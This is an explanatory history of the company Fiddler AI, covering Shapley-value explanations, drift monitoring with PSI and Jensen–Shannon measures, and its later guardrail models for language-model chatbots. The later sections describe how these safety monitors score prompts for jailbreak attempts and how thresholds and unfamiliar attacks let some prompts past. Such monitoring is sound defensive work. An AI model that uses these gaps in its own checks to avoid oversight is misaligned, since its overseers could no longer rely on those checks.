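# How Fiddler AI moved from explainable AI to model monitoring to trust in language models and agents

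## Explainable AI as the founding product, 2018–2019

Fiddler AI is a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells software for understanding and supervising other companies' AI systems. Krishna Gade and Amit Paka founded it in October 2018 as Fiddler Labs. It began as an explainable-AI company, then moved to "Model Performance Management" and later to AI observability. By 2026 it was offering a "control plane" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using other software. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy it, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026).

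Fiddler's first product dealt with machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past examples how to turn inputs into a prediction. A bank might train one on old loans so that it takes an applicant's income and debts and returns a score. Once the bank uses the model to score real applicants, the model is in production. Many such models are black boxes, meaning you can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the model gets from one to the other (Gilson, 2022). Explainable AI refers to methods of finding out why a model gave a particular output, for instance why an applicant scored 0.55 and not 0.80.

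### From the News Feed to a start-up

Gade encountered the problem at Facebook, where he ran a team that built tools for the engineers who ranked the News Feed. He told the podcast Datacast that Facebook ranked the feed with a simple statistical model in 2012 and within four years had moved to large combinations of models, including neural networks. When an employee complained about a bad feed, engineers could spend hours working out whether the data, the model or one of its inputs was at fault. An intern's project grew into a "feed debugger", which showed which inputs had moved a story up or down and whether an out-of-date model was running. The team also built "Why am I seeing this?", which gave a readable reason for each story. Facebook released it to employees first and to users later. Gade reasoned that most companies, unlike Facebook and Google, could not build such tools for themselves.

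Paka had been his classmate at the University of Minnesota and his colleague at Microsoft. Paka had since worked at Samsung on product recommendations in a shopping app, and had trouble understanding some of the AI's choices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs raises $10.2M to develop its artificial intelligence engine* (2019).

Fiddler's first pitch was broader than explainable AI. In its founding post, the company named two obstacles to the use of AI in business, the cost of building it and a lack of trust in it, and compared its planned product to the platforms that Facebook, Google and Uber had built to run all their machine learning. By September 2019 Fiddler was offering a narrower product that was easier to buy, a "pluggable" Explainable AI Engine. Customers could connect their data and models to it without moving them, and it explained individual predictions, tracked performance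 and let auditors look for bias.

Fiddler's post announcing its new funding illustrates the idea with an invented case. A customer over 65 asks her bank for a higher credit line, the model returns a low score, and nobody at the bank can tell her why. The engine would reveal that the model had been trained only on data from people aged 20 to 60, which made her an outlier. An explanation of the prediction alone might point to her age, but finding the gap also requires examining the training data, so the product had to connect to both the model and its data.

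That funding was a $10.2 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Lux Capital led the round, which brought the total to $13.2 million. Lightspeed's *Fiddler Labs and the Future of AI* (2019), published in February to explain its earlier seed investment, describes an engine aimed at the business risks of model bias, compliance, black boxes and data privacy, for organisations that could not hire enough specialists to deal with these themselves. In comments to VentureBeat, Bilal Zuberi of Lux asked, "How can you make significant, mission-critical decisions without explainability and transparency?"

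Both investors were betting that the need for explainable AI would grow. VentureBeat described Fiddler's work with several Fortune 500 companies as "proofs of concept", meaning trials, and general release was still a year off. IBM, Microsoft and Google had all published free, open-source tools for the same purpose. When Google's cloud business launched its own explanation service, Fiddler replied in *Explainable AI Goes Mainstream But Who Should Be Explaining?* that a company that builds models should not also explain them. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, though it also served Fiddler's interests as an independent vendor.

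### How a Shapley value divides a prediction

The engine explained predictions with feature attributions, which give each input, or feature, a share of the credit or blame for a prediction. One way to calculate the shares comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds when joining the others. For a model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

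Suppose a hypothetical loan model has two inputs, income and debt. The approval score is 0.50, the typical score, when neither input is known. It is 0.70 with income only, 0.40 with debt only, and 0.55 with both. An input's effect on the score depends on whether it is added first or second, so the rule averages its effect over both orders.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |
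| Debt, then income | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.175 | −0.125 |

Income gets +0.175 and debt −0.125. Together they make +0.05, exactly the distance from the typical score to this applicant's. For any number of inputs M, the share of input i is

φᵢ = (1/M) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(M − 1, |S|)

Here S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set; v(S) is the change in the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S; and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. Input i's share is the average of what it adds to sets of each size, averaged again over the sizes. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an input that never changes anything gets zero, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and when two games are added together,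 each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

The Shapley formula suits a vendor like Fiddler because it uses only the model's predictions. Fiddler needs permission only to send inputs and read the predictions, whether the customer's model is a neural network or a collection of decision trees. The main alternative, Integrated Gradients, follows how the prediction changes along a path from a neutral input to the real one. It is faster on large neural networks, and Ankur Taly, who helped invent it at Google, had joined Fiddler. But it needs access to the model's gradients, which measure how steeply the prediction changes with each input, and decision trees have no usable gradients. Fiddler's *Should you explain your predictions with SHAP or IG* therefore recommends Integrated Gradients where gradients exist and Shapley methods everywhere else.

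The method requires a lot of computation. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations of known and unknown inputs, and thirty give more than a billion, so in practice the software samples some of them and estimates the rest. Fiddler acknowledged in its guide that it knew of no systematic study of how good the estimates are.

### Compared with whom?

The phrase "with neither input known" raises a harder problem, because a model usually cannot run with an input missing. The software has to fill the gap with other values, typically from other people's records, and somebody has to choose whose records to use. In the month of the funding round, Fiddler researchers Merrick and Taly (2019) took up that choice in *The Explanation Game*. They showed that several popular methods give different answers for the same prediction even when computed exactly, although all of them are defended on the grounds that Shapley's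 rule is unique.

The simplest example is a model that recommends movers for hire. Its inputs are whether the applicant is a man and whether the applicant lifts well, but it uses only the first. For a man who lifts well, the SHAP method, as originally defined, gives 0.05 to each input, as though the model had used both. KernelSHAP, a variant, gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. Another method, IME, gives 0.50 to sex.

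The results differ because the methods use different comparison groups. Nine in ten applicants in the example are men, so the average score is 0.90, which leaves only 0.10 for KernelSHAP to attribute. IME treats all combinations of inputs as equally common, so half its comparison group are women and 0.50 is left to explain. SHAP fills in the missing inputs using applicants who share the known ones. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a score of 1, and SHAP gives lifting some of the credit even though it played no part in the decision. Anyone who used that result to check the model for sex discrimination would have understated the discrimination by half.

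Merrick and Taly's remedy is to state the comparison group explicitly as part of the question. They tested this on a model trained on data from the loan company Lending Club, which had given a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, enough for a refusal. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the default score, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, recent accounts contributed 0.11, credit score and income 0.02 each, and debt-to-income ratio 0.03. A bank that used the first calculation to explain the refusal would have left out three reasons that appear in the second, which is closer to what a refused borrower wants to know.

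They also added margins of error, which the existing methods lacked. For a model of bicycle rentals, a sample of 100 comparison records put the average effect of the hour of day between −36 and +15, so even its direction was uncertain. The full test data narrowed this to between 0 and about 5. That small average was still misleading, because the hour was the largest single influence in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative effects cancelled out.

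This research went into Fiddler's product, whose current documentation, *Point Explainability*, describes a "Fiddler SHAP" method that builds on the paper. The method can give one set of reasons relative to applicants in the same region and another relative to those in the same profession. This is less misleading than a single list, but it also lets whoever picks the comparison group influence the explanation.

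### The case for not using black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can badly hurt someone, organisations should use models simple enough for people to read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that a perfectly accurate explanation would make the black box unnecessary, while an imperfect one is sometimes wrong and the user cannot tell when.

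Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that it may have done so only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation can match a model's predictions closely and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. She adds that a published model of three rules, using age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, with its 130 or more factors, on data from one Florida county.

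Rudin's criticism applies only partly to Fiddler. Shapley attributions are computed by querying the original model, so there is no second model whose predictions could differ from the original's. The mover example still illustrates her complaint, because it gives credit to an input the model ignores. Merrick and Taly prove that their formulation avoids this error by always giving such an input zero credit. Their formulation does not address her broader point that a list of shares leaves out how the inputs work together, or the question of why a lender needs a black box at all.

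The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate. *Explaining AI*, a set of Data Council conference slides, argues that simple models can perform worse and can even discriminate more. Some years later, in an interview for AIM Research's *Unlocking AI for All*, Gade was milder. He called the trade-off between accuracy and explainability "somewhat true", clearly so for images and language, but granted that simpler models can often predict credit risk effectively. That is a large concession, because Fiddler's early sales effort centred on finance. A better defence is practical. Rudin herself accepts that readable models take skill and effort to build and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Fiddler was selling to banks that already ran black boxes and had to answer for those models' decisions in the meantime.

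### What the law required and what Fiddler said it required

Lending suited the sales pitch because American lenders already had to explain refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to notify the applicant and give reasons, whatever software it uses. Skadden's *Reconciling AI With Fair Lending and Consumer Protection* (2024) describes how the federal consumer finance regulator later used these notices to enforce explainability in AI lending. The act does not require lenders to use Shapley values or an outside vendor.

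Fiddler's funding post listed this act with the Fair Credit Reporting Act and SR 11-7, and called all three guidelines. The two acts are statutes, while SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance on how banks should test and control their models. Fiddler acknowledged that banks already vetted models diligently under these rules, but argued that their procedures suited older, simpler models. From this, the company inferred that banks would "need tools like Fiddler" for new ones.

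The gap is wider for Europe. According to the same post, the General Data Protection Regulation gives customers a right to an explanation of "any automated decision". Article 22, which Rudin quotes, is narrower. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. She also points out that if a company supplies an explanation, it is unclear whether it must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. An attribution based on a badly chosen comparison group might therefore satisfy the regulation.

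The subject reached the newspapers in November 2019, when the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap, and New York's financial regulator said it would investigate (Chatham House, *Is AI innately sexist?*, 2020). Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, denied using gender in its decisions.

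Fiddler took the dispute as proof of its argument. In its post on who should do the explaining, it blamed such controversies on black boxes and claimed "substantial proof in favor of bias" from the examples customers had reported. In March 2021, however, the trade publication Banking Dive ran the headline "Goldman cleared of bias claims in NYDFS's Apple Card probe", which the essay *Apple Card never intended to offend* lists among its sources. The case is better evidence that explanations can help with questions about individual decisions. A couple wanted to know why two people with shared finances got such different limits, and an attribution with the husband as the comparison would have addressed that question. Determining whether the bank had treated women unfairly required an investigation across many customers.

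### Monitoring was already in the product

Fiddler's turn to monitoring, which began in 2020, looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of business, because accounts from 2019 already describe monitoring as part of its work. In September 2019, VentureBeat described a module that continuously watched models for outliers, errors and data drift (a shift in the data a model receives) and alerted the right person. Fiddler promised in its funding post to "continuously monitor" models in production. Later that year, Business Insider introduced the company as one that "monitors and evaluates" the AI tools its customers had deployed. At Facebook, Gade's feed debugger had similarly caught stale models and bad data in a running system.

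## Model Performance Management, 2020–2022

In 2020 Fiddler began to put monitoring first and to use explanation to find out what had set off an alarm. In Fiddler's *Explainable Monitoring*, posted that April, Gade starts with the pandemic and lists five problems that affect models in production: falling accuracy, changes in the incoming data, faulty data feeds, outliers and bias. Monitoring software can detect these by tracking metrics. An engineer then uses explanation to decide whether to retrain the model or repair a data feed.

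The product's name changed more slowly than the product itself. In *Accelerating AI in the Time of COVID-19* (2020), Fiddler was still selling an "Explainable AI Platform". "Model Performance Management" (MPM) first appears in a title in Fiddler's blog index on 22 March 2021. Another announcement that year used "Model Performance Monitoring", so the wording had probably not settled.

### A feedback loop around the model

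Fiddler's March post, *Introducing ML Model Performance Management*, borrows the distinction between open and closed loops from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with controlling changing systems. A dishwasher is an open loop because it runs for a set time however dirty the plates are, while cruise control is a closed loop because it measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle. Gade argued that most companies ran their models as open loops, without using a model's results to inform its next version.

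MPM was meant to work alongside the software that companies already used to train and run models. Engineers would first log their training and test data and look for poor inputs or unintended bias. They would then validate the trained model, explain its predictions and keep reports for compliance staff. Before replacing a model, they could test the new one against the old one's record in production. After launch, MPM would monitor performance, drift and bias and send alerts. Engineers would find the cause of each alert and use what they learned to retrain the model. Fairness checks came before and after launch, because a model can pass its tests and still become biased when its data change.

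If a customer complained about an old loan refusal, a bank could also use the stored records to reproduce the prediction and explain it.

The comparison with cruise control overstates how much MPM automated. Cruise control adjusts the throttle by itself, while MPM took measurements and sent alerts, and problems were corrected only if people decided what to do and acted.

### How drift detection works

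A lender may not learn for months or years whether a borrower defaults, so it can't immediately check its model's accuracy. But it has the applicants' incomes and the model's scores right away. Drift detection compares these with data from a reference period, usually the training data, to give an early warning that accuracy may have fallen.

The software sorts the values of an input into bands and works out what share falls into each band, once for the reference period and once for a recent period. It then combines the differences into one number. Banks often use the population stability index, or PSI:

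PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is a band's share in the reference period, a is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum covers all the bands. Suppose a lender's applicants used to split evenly between two income bands, and 70 percent now fall in the lower one.

| Income band | Reference | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50% | 70% | 0.20 × ln(0.70 / 0.50) = 0.067 |
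| Higher | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.169 |

The index is about 0.17. The rule of thumb in Fiddler's *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)* is that a value below 0.1 means the two periods are similar, 0.1 to 0.2 means a moderate difference, and anything higher is a strong reason to build a new model on recent data. An alert goes out if the index passes the customer's threshold.

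These cut-offs are conventions, and the index also depends on the choice of bands. Suppose the lender had used four bands with 25 percent of applicants in each, and the shares are now 45, 25, 15 and 15 percent. The lower two bands still hold 70 percent, but the index is 0.22, high enough to recommend a new model. An empty band can make the index infinite, so Fiddler adds one to every band's count. According to its current documentation, Fiddler uses ten equal-width bands by default and also offers the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is always finite.

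When the model's outputs have drifted, the engineer looks for the inputs responsible. An input can change a lot without affecting the predictions if the model hardly uses it, so Fiddler's *How to Detect Model Drift in ML Monitoring*, from August 2020, combines drift with feature attributions. In the current product, each input's score is its drift multiplied by its impact on predictions. For example, if income has a drift of 0.17 and an impact of 0.40, it scores 0.068, and the engineer should look at it before the applicant's phone type, which scores 0.010 if its drift is 0.50 but its impact is only 0.02. Fiddler describes this score as a heuristic, which is fair because it considers each input separately. The engineer then compares the two sets of data, examines the affected cases and decides whether to retrain.

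A high index does not prove that the model has become worse. The lender may have opened in a poorer area, and the model may predict defaults among the new applicants as accurately as it did among the old ones. Trusting a low index is more dangerous. In a recession, people at every income level may become more likely to default while the mix of applicants stays the same. This is concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the true outcome. An unchanged model still gives these applicants the same scores, so neither its inputs nor its outputs drift while losses rise. Fiddler described drift in predictions as "a good proxy" for concept drift, which is too strong, because an unchanged model's predictions drift only if its inputs change.

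### The Series B and its two labels

On 17 June 2021 Fiddler announced a $32 million Series B, its second large round of venture capital, led by Insight Partners. In the press release, Fiddler (2021) called the product a "Model Performance Management platform powered by Explainable AI". In a post about the round, Fiddler also said the product was now generally available and could process tens of thousands of events per second.

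Gade told AIwire in *Fiddler AI Gets $32M in Series B Funding* that explainable AI "becomes an enabler" when a company has too many models to track, and he called monitoring models at scale "our focus area". The press release quoted one customer, the head of data science at the financial company Brex, who wanted "validation and monitoring" across the business and did not mention explanation.

The press was slower to drop the term "explainable AI." In *Fortune*, Vanian (2021), *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup*, described Fiddler's tools as a way to help engineers monitor machine-learning systems, but the headline kept the older term. He also warned that buying such tools does not solve the problem, just as security software does not protect a company that ignores its alerts.

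### Why the emphasis changed

In the press release, Fiddler gave three reasons why MPM was becoming more important. The pandemic had changed people's behaviour so sharply that many models had trouble keeping up. There had been prominent cases of alleged bias, such as the Apple Card. Regulation was also coming, with more than 600 AI policy initiatives worldwide. Fiddler did not mention competition or how engineers were using explanations, but there is reason to think both mattered.

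Outside reporting supports the point about the pandemic. Castellanos (2020) reported in WSJ Pro in June that some companies were monitoring and retraining models built on older data. A KPMG executive gave the example of banks' investment recommendations, which now had to allow for a client's risk of catching Covid-19. TechCrunch's *How to diagnose and treat machine learning models afflicted by COVID-19* (2020) describes concept drift as a current problem. But Fiddler was already offering drift monitoring in 2019, so the pandemic can at most have made an existing feature easier to sell. Bias and regulation explain the change less well, because Fiddler had already used both to sell explanations in 2019.

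*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is the best evidence of how companies used explanations. The paper, which Fiddler's Ankur Taly co-authored, draws on interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Fiddler led the first of two sets, about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. They wanted help with debugging, drift after launch, explaining decisions to customers and passing internal audits. One organisation could already measure each input's drift but wanted to "cross-reference" it with the inputs that mattered most to the model. Fiddler was offering this comparison by August 2020.

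The second group was about thirty people at roughly twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Engineers were the most common users of explanations, and mainly used them for debugging. Of eight uses selected in the paper, five served engineers, and the others served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people affected by the decisions. This supports Fiddler's move towards tools for engineers, although the engineers were mostly checking models before launch. The case for monitoring in production rests more on the interviews with the first group, and a company with a product to sell conducted those.

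Demand for explanation continued, however. In October 2020 the venture capital firm Wing surveyed 320 senior data scientists, and 46 percent named explainability as a challenge, according to insideHPC's *New Survey of Data Science Pros* (2020). Data labelling came second with 29 percent. Fiddler therefore had good reason to keep explanation in the product while expanding its offering.

Banks had their own reason to buy monitoring. Under SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk, they were supposed to check that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance probably helped Fiddler's sales, but it dates from 2011, so it cannot explain why the company changed its emphasis in 2020.

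In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced that guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still covers validation and monitoring but sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. In a later framework for bank examiners, the OCC (2026) confirmed that the guidance's principles apply to other AI models, which include the kind Fiddler was monitoring in 2021.

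Competition may have pushed Fiddler in the same direction. Vanian pointed out that Fiddler's larger rivals in explanation, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had more customers. But the monitoring market was getting crowded too. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor and Clarify, which help customers compare live data with a baseline. The startup Arize was selling "observability" and explained its drift measures in *Using Statistical Distances for Machine Learning Observability* (2021). *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, 2020), a research workshop paper, had already presented drift detection, outlier detection and explanation as parts of the same job, with open-source tools for each.

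Fiddler used explainable AI (XAI) to set itself apart from other monitoring companies. Its profile on the software review site G2 claims that "unlike observability solutions, Fiddler integrates deep XAI and analytics".

### Text, images and optional explanations

On 28 July 2022, Fiddler extended MPM to models that work with text and images, as SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs upgrades its AI model monitoring platform* (2022) reported. The customer's system represents each photograph or piece of text as a long list of numbers, and Fiddler's software groups similar lists into clusters. These clusters replace the bands used for values such as income, and the software compares the shares as before. Fiddler suggested that a manufacturer could use this to notice when the defects on its production line changed.

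The release also let customers give rare classes more weight in the stability index. Suppose the share of transactions that a model marks as fraud doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Without weights, the index is only about 0.0007, because 99.8 percent of transactions are still not marked as fraud. If the weights make the two classes equal in the reference period, the same doubling produces an index of about 0.12, which counts as a moderate change.

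Fiddler separated the monitoring interface from the explanation interface, which made explanation, its founding product, optional. A customer could then start monitoring with only a reference dataset and a record of the model's inputs and outputs. Two years later, after complaints about the size of model files and the difficulty of setting models up, *Release Notes* (Cartacio and Sharma, 2024) announced that customers could upload their own figures for each input's impact. According to the current documentation, the impact column stays blank until the customer supplies those figures, so linking drift to its likely causes now depends on them.

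OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Fiddler's February 2023 product release was still for Model Performance Management, and that month the company published the last part of a series on monitoring text and image models.

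## Observability and trust for language models, 2023–2025

After ChatGPT appeared, companies began building products on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer prompts in free text. Fiddler had designed its tools for loan scores and fraud flags, and they worked poorly with these models.

A company with a chatbot usually rented the model from OpenAI or another provider. It could send prompts and read answers, but it had no access to the model's gradients or training data. It therefore could not use Integrated Gradients or search the training data for gaps, as in Fiddler's example of the bank customer over 65. Shapley values need only queries, but they divide a numerical output among the inputs, and an LLM returns text. Even if the text were converted to a number, a 200-word prompt has 2²⁰⁰ combinations of included and omitted words, and the provider charged for every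 query.

Language models were also hard to monitor. Fiddler measured drift by sorting the values in each column of a table into bands, but a customer's question is text, with no columns to sort. Accuracy was even harder to measure. A lender can eventually check each prediction against whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, but a good summary of a contract can be worded in many ways, and usually nobody has written a correct one to compare it with.

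### From model performance to observability

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Fiddler began calling its product an AI observability platform. AI observability means recording and measuring what an AI system does in use, so that people can find and trace its faults. Fiddler's competitor Arize already used the term. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Introduces End-to-End Workflow for Robust Generative AI* opens with ChatGPT and calls the product the "Fiddler AI Observability platform". The same post announced a tool called Fiddler Auditor. Patterson (2023) listed that tool on 19 June in *Fiddler Auditor*, so the new name was in use by then.

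The 2023 post included the slogan "build trust into AI", but "trust" became part of a product name only in 2024, with the Trust Service. By early December 2024, Fiddler AI listed the service prominently in its website menu, and Explainable AI had become one feature among several.

The Auditor was a free, open-source tool for testing an LLM before launch. A developer supplied a prompt and the desired answer, and the Auditor checked whether the answer held up when the prompt was reworded. According to Help Net Security's *Fiddler Auditor*, it could also try hostile prompts and unusual inputs. In Fiddler's demonstration, which used one of OpenAI's older models, only one of five rewordings of a prompt produced the desired answer. Five rewordings are too few to estimate how often the model fails, but they show a fault that a single test would miss.

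The Auditor could not monitor a live chatbot because the developer had to know the right answer in advance. For live chatbots, Fiddler offered charts of cost, delay and toxicity. It calculated toxicity with methods from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

### Measuring a shift in text

In 2022, Fiddler had also introduced a way to measure drift in text. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) described the method and tested it. Four of the five researchers worked at Fiddler.

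The software works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. OpenAI's Ada-002 model produces 1,536 numbers per text. Splitting each number into just two bands would create 2¹⁵³⁶ combinations, nearly all of them empty, which is why Fiddler uses clusters instead. An algorithm called k-means finds them in the reference texts, and each new text goes to the cluster with the nearest centre. The software then compares the old and new shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

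JSD = ½ Σ p × ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q × ln(q / m)

Here p is a cluster's share in the reference period, q is its share now, and m is the average of the two. If a bank's chatbot used to get 50 percent of its questions about cards, 30 percent about loans and 20 percent about fees, and now gets 30, 30 and 40 percent, the divergence is about 0.03. It would be 0 if the shares had not changed and about 0.69 if the old and new questions shared no clusters.

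The researchers compared six kinds of embedding on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. For the posts and comments, they created drift by drawing more or fewer texts from chosen categories, such as science. For the reviews, they compared 2006 and 2007 with later years. OpenAI's two Ada models and the Universal Sentence Encoder, an earlier model, picked up the changes well. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, picked them up poorly, and the other two were inconsistent. Using more than about ten clusters added little.

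Gupta and colleagues conclude that embeddings from LLMs are especially sensitive to drift. Their results only partly support this, because the Universal Sentence Encoder, which they classed as a conventional baseline, did about as well as the LLMs. The experiments also measured only how strongly the drift score responded to changes in the texts, so they don't show whether a model's answers get worse when the score rises.

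A more persuasive case comes from a customer, an online design platform that used the method on 1.3 million search queries over two and a half months, with 500,000 earlier queries as the reference. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high, and most of it came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and non-English queries. The cause was a change in how the platform processed such queries. Users also wanted to know what each cluster meant, so Fiddler added sample texts and a list of each cluster's most distinctive words.

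*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes taking embeddings from the LLM in use instead of from a separate embedding model, which may represent the text differently than the LLM does. Customers who rent a closed LLM usually cannot do this.

### How the Trust Service scores a conversation

Drift can show that users are asking about something new, but not that an answer is false or abusive. In 2024, The American Bazaar reported, Fiddler launched the Trust Service, which scores individual prompts and answers. Fiddler trained its own smaller language models, called Trust Models, to produce the scores. In January 2025 it added Guardrails, which let an application act on the scores while the user waits.

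For example, when a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents receives a prompt, it first sends the prompt to the safety model. That model returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of eleven categories, including violent content, illegal content and "jailbreaking", an attempt to talk an LLM out of its safety rules. If a score passes the customer's threshold, the chatbot refuses the prompt. Otherwise the LLM writes an answer, and the chatbot sends it with the source documents to the faithfulness model, which scores how well the documents support it. Another model looks for personal data. According to Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Guardrails*, staff can follow the risky prompts and answers on dashboards and investigate them. A customer can also log the scores without blocking anything.

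Fiddler AI's product documentation, *Guardrails*, includes a sample prompt from someone who promises to wreak havoc on the world. It scores 0.119 for "harmful", so the chatbot would have refused it under the old recommended threshold of 0.1. In 2026 Fiddler recalibrated the model and raised the threshold to 0.5, which would let a prompt with the same score through. The sample score may come from the old model, but customers clearly cannot keep their thresholds when the model changes. Fiddler warns that keeping 0.1 would block harmless text.

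The personal-data model also returns the position of each item so the application can redact it. In the documentation's example, it finds Jane Smith's email address, office address and phone number. Her name is missing from the results, although names are on the default detection list.

### Small models or a general judge

The common alternative is "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large general-purpose model grades each answer. It is easy to set up because the customer can describe the grading rules in plain language. Fiddler AI claims that its own models are cheaper to run and 10 to 100 times faster, with comparable quality. They can also run inside the customer's cloud. A hospital that uses an outside judge to check answers about patients has to send those answers to another company.

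Fiddler later used the term "Evaluation Trust Tax" for the fee that an outside LLM provider charges for each evaluation. Fiddler AI's *Hidden Costs of Calling External LLMs* estimates this cost at about $260,000 a year for 500,000 traces a day, or about 0.14 cents per trace. A trace is the record of one run of an application. The estimate rises to $2.6 million for 5 million traces a day, while Fiddler claims that a customer using its own models would pay the same at either volume. Fiddler AI's *Total Cost of Ownership for Evaluating Agents* qualifies this claim by describing the cost of Fiddler's models as a "step function", meaning that it rises in jumps. The word "tax" also obscures that Fiddler's customers pay for software and computers too.

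Arize's *LLM evaluation costs* recommends saving money differently, by scoring only a sample of traffic and keeping expensive judges for uncertain or important cases. Fiddler correctly objects that a 10 percent sample leaves a rare attack with a 90 percent chance of escaping any check. Fiddler also argues, less convincingly, that companies cannot rely on sampling because rules such as SR 11-7 demand complete audit trails. A company can record every answer and score only some, and the guidance that replaced SR 11-7 excludes generative AI.

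On accuracy, Fiddler cites research from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, that tested ten guardrail models. The 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma was right 62.4 percent of the time and the 9-billion version 54.7 percent, and the smaller LlamaGuard model also beat the larger one. These results don't support Fiddler's conclusion that specialised models beat general-purpose ones, because ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard are specialised at every size. In the same research, the best model's accuracy fell from 85.3 percent on known threats to 33.8 percent on new ones. Fiddler treats this drop as a reason to check all traffic, but that would not help a model catch attacks it fails to recognise.

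Fiddler has since moved towards using general-purpose LLMs alongside its Trust Models. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Centor Models* describes a feature that passes unfamiliar inputs to a general-purpose model, which Fiddler hosts so that the data stay in the customer's environment. Some of Fiddler's other evaluators use outside LLMs. Fiddler renamed the Trust Models "Centor Models" on 19 May 2026, according to Fiddler AI's *Product Releases* (2026).

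### What the advertised figures compare

On its landing page *Enterprise AI Observability and Security*, Fiddler AI advertised Trust Models that respond in under 100 milliseconds and are "6x cheaper, and 50% more accurate", but did not name the product it was comparing them with. The response time depends on the length of the input, the location and the load on the system, according to a footnote in Fiddler AI's *AI Observability Should Address Security Requirements*.

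Fiddler AI's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) reports a test the company ran on public datasets that April. Each cell below gives the F1 score and the response time. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a check catches most of the bad cases and most of its alerts are right.

| Check | Trust Models | Amazon Bedrock | Azure AI Content Safety | OpenAI Moderation | Ragas with GPT-4o as judge |
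|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.94, 105 ms | 0.92, 260 ms | 0.87, 165 ms | – | – |
| Toxicity | 0.91, 120 ms | 0.88, 260 ms | 0.77, 165 ms | 0.88, 200 ms | – |
| Faithfulness | 0.84, 120 ms | 0.80, 260 ms | 0.74, 165 ms | – | 0.74, 8,200 ms |

The Trust Models came first on every check and were 68 times faster than the GPT-4o judge, but the advertised figures do not match the results. All three response times are above 100 milliseconds. Fiddler's prices were 2 to 27 times lower than its rivals', depending on the check and the rival, but none of the ratios it reports is 6. The largest lead in F1 is 0.91 against Azure's 0.77, or 18 percent, and the lead over Amazon is never more than 0.04.

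Fiddler chose the rivals and ran the test itself, and no outside group appears to have published such a test. The company now advertises response times under 80 milliseconds and costs "up to 98%" lower. The 98% figure comes from Fiddler's own calculator, which compares the cost of checking every trace with Fiddler's models to the cost of checking a tenth of them with outside LLMs.

### When harmful prompts are rare

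Fiddler's test data had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but harmful prompts may be rare in real use. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts were harmful, a check that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones.

| Data | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
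| Balanced test: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 900 | 10 | 99% | 0.94 |
| Live traffic: 1,000 harmful, 999,000 harmless | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.15 |

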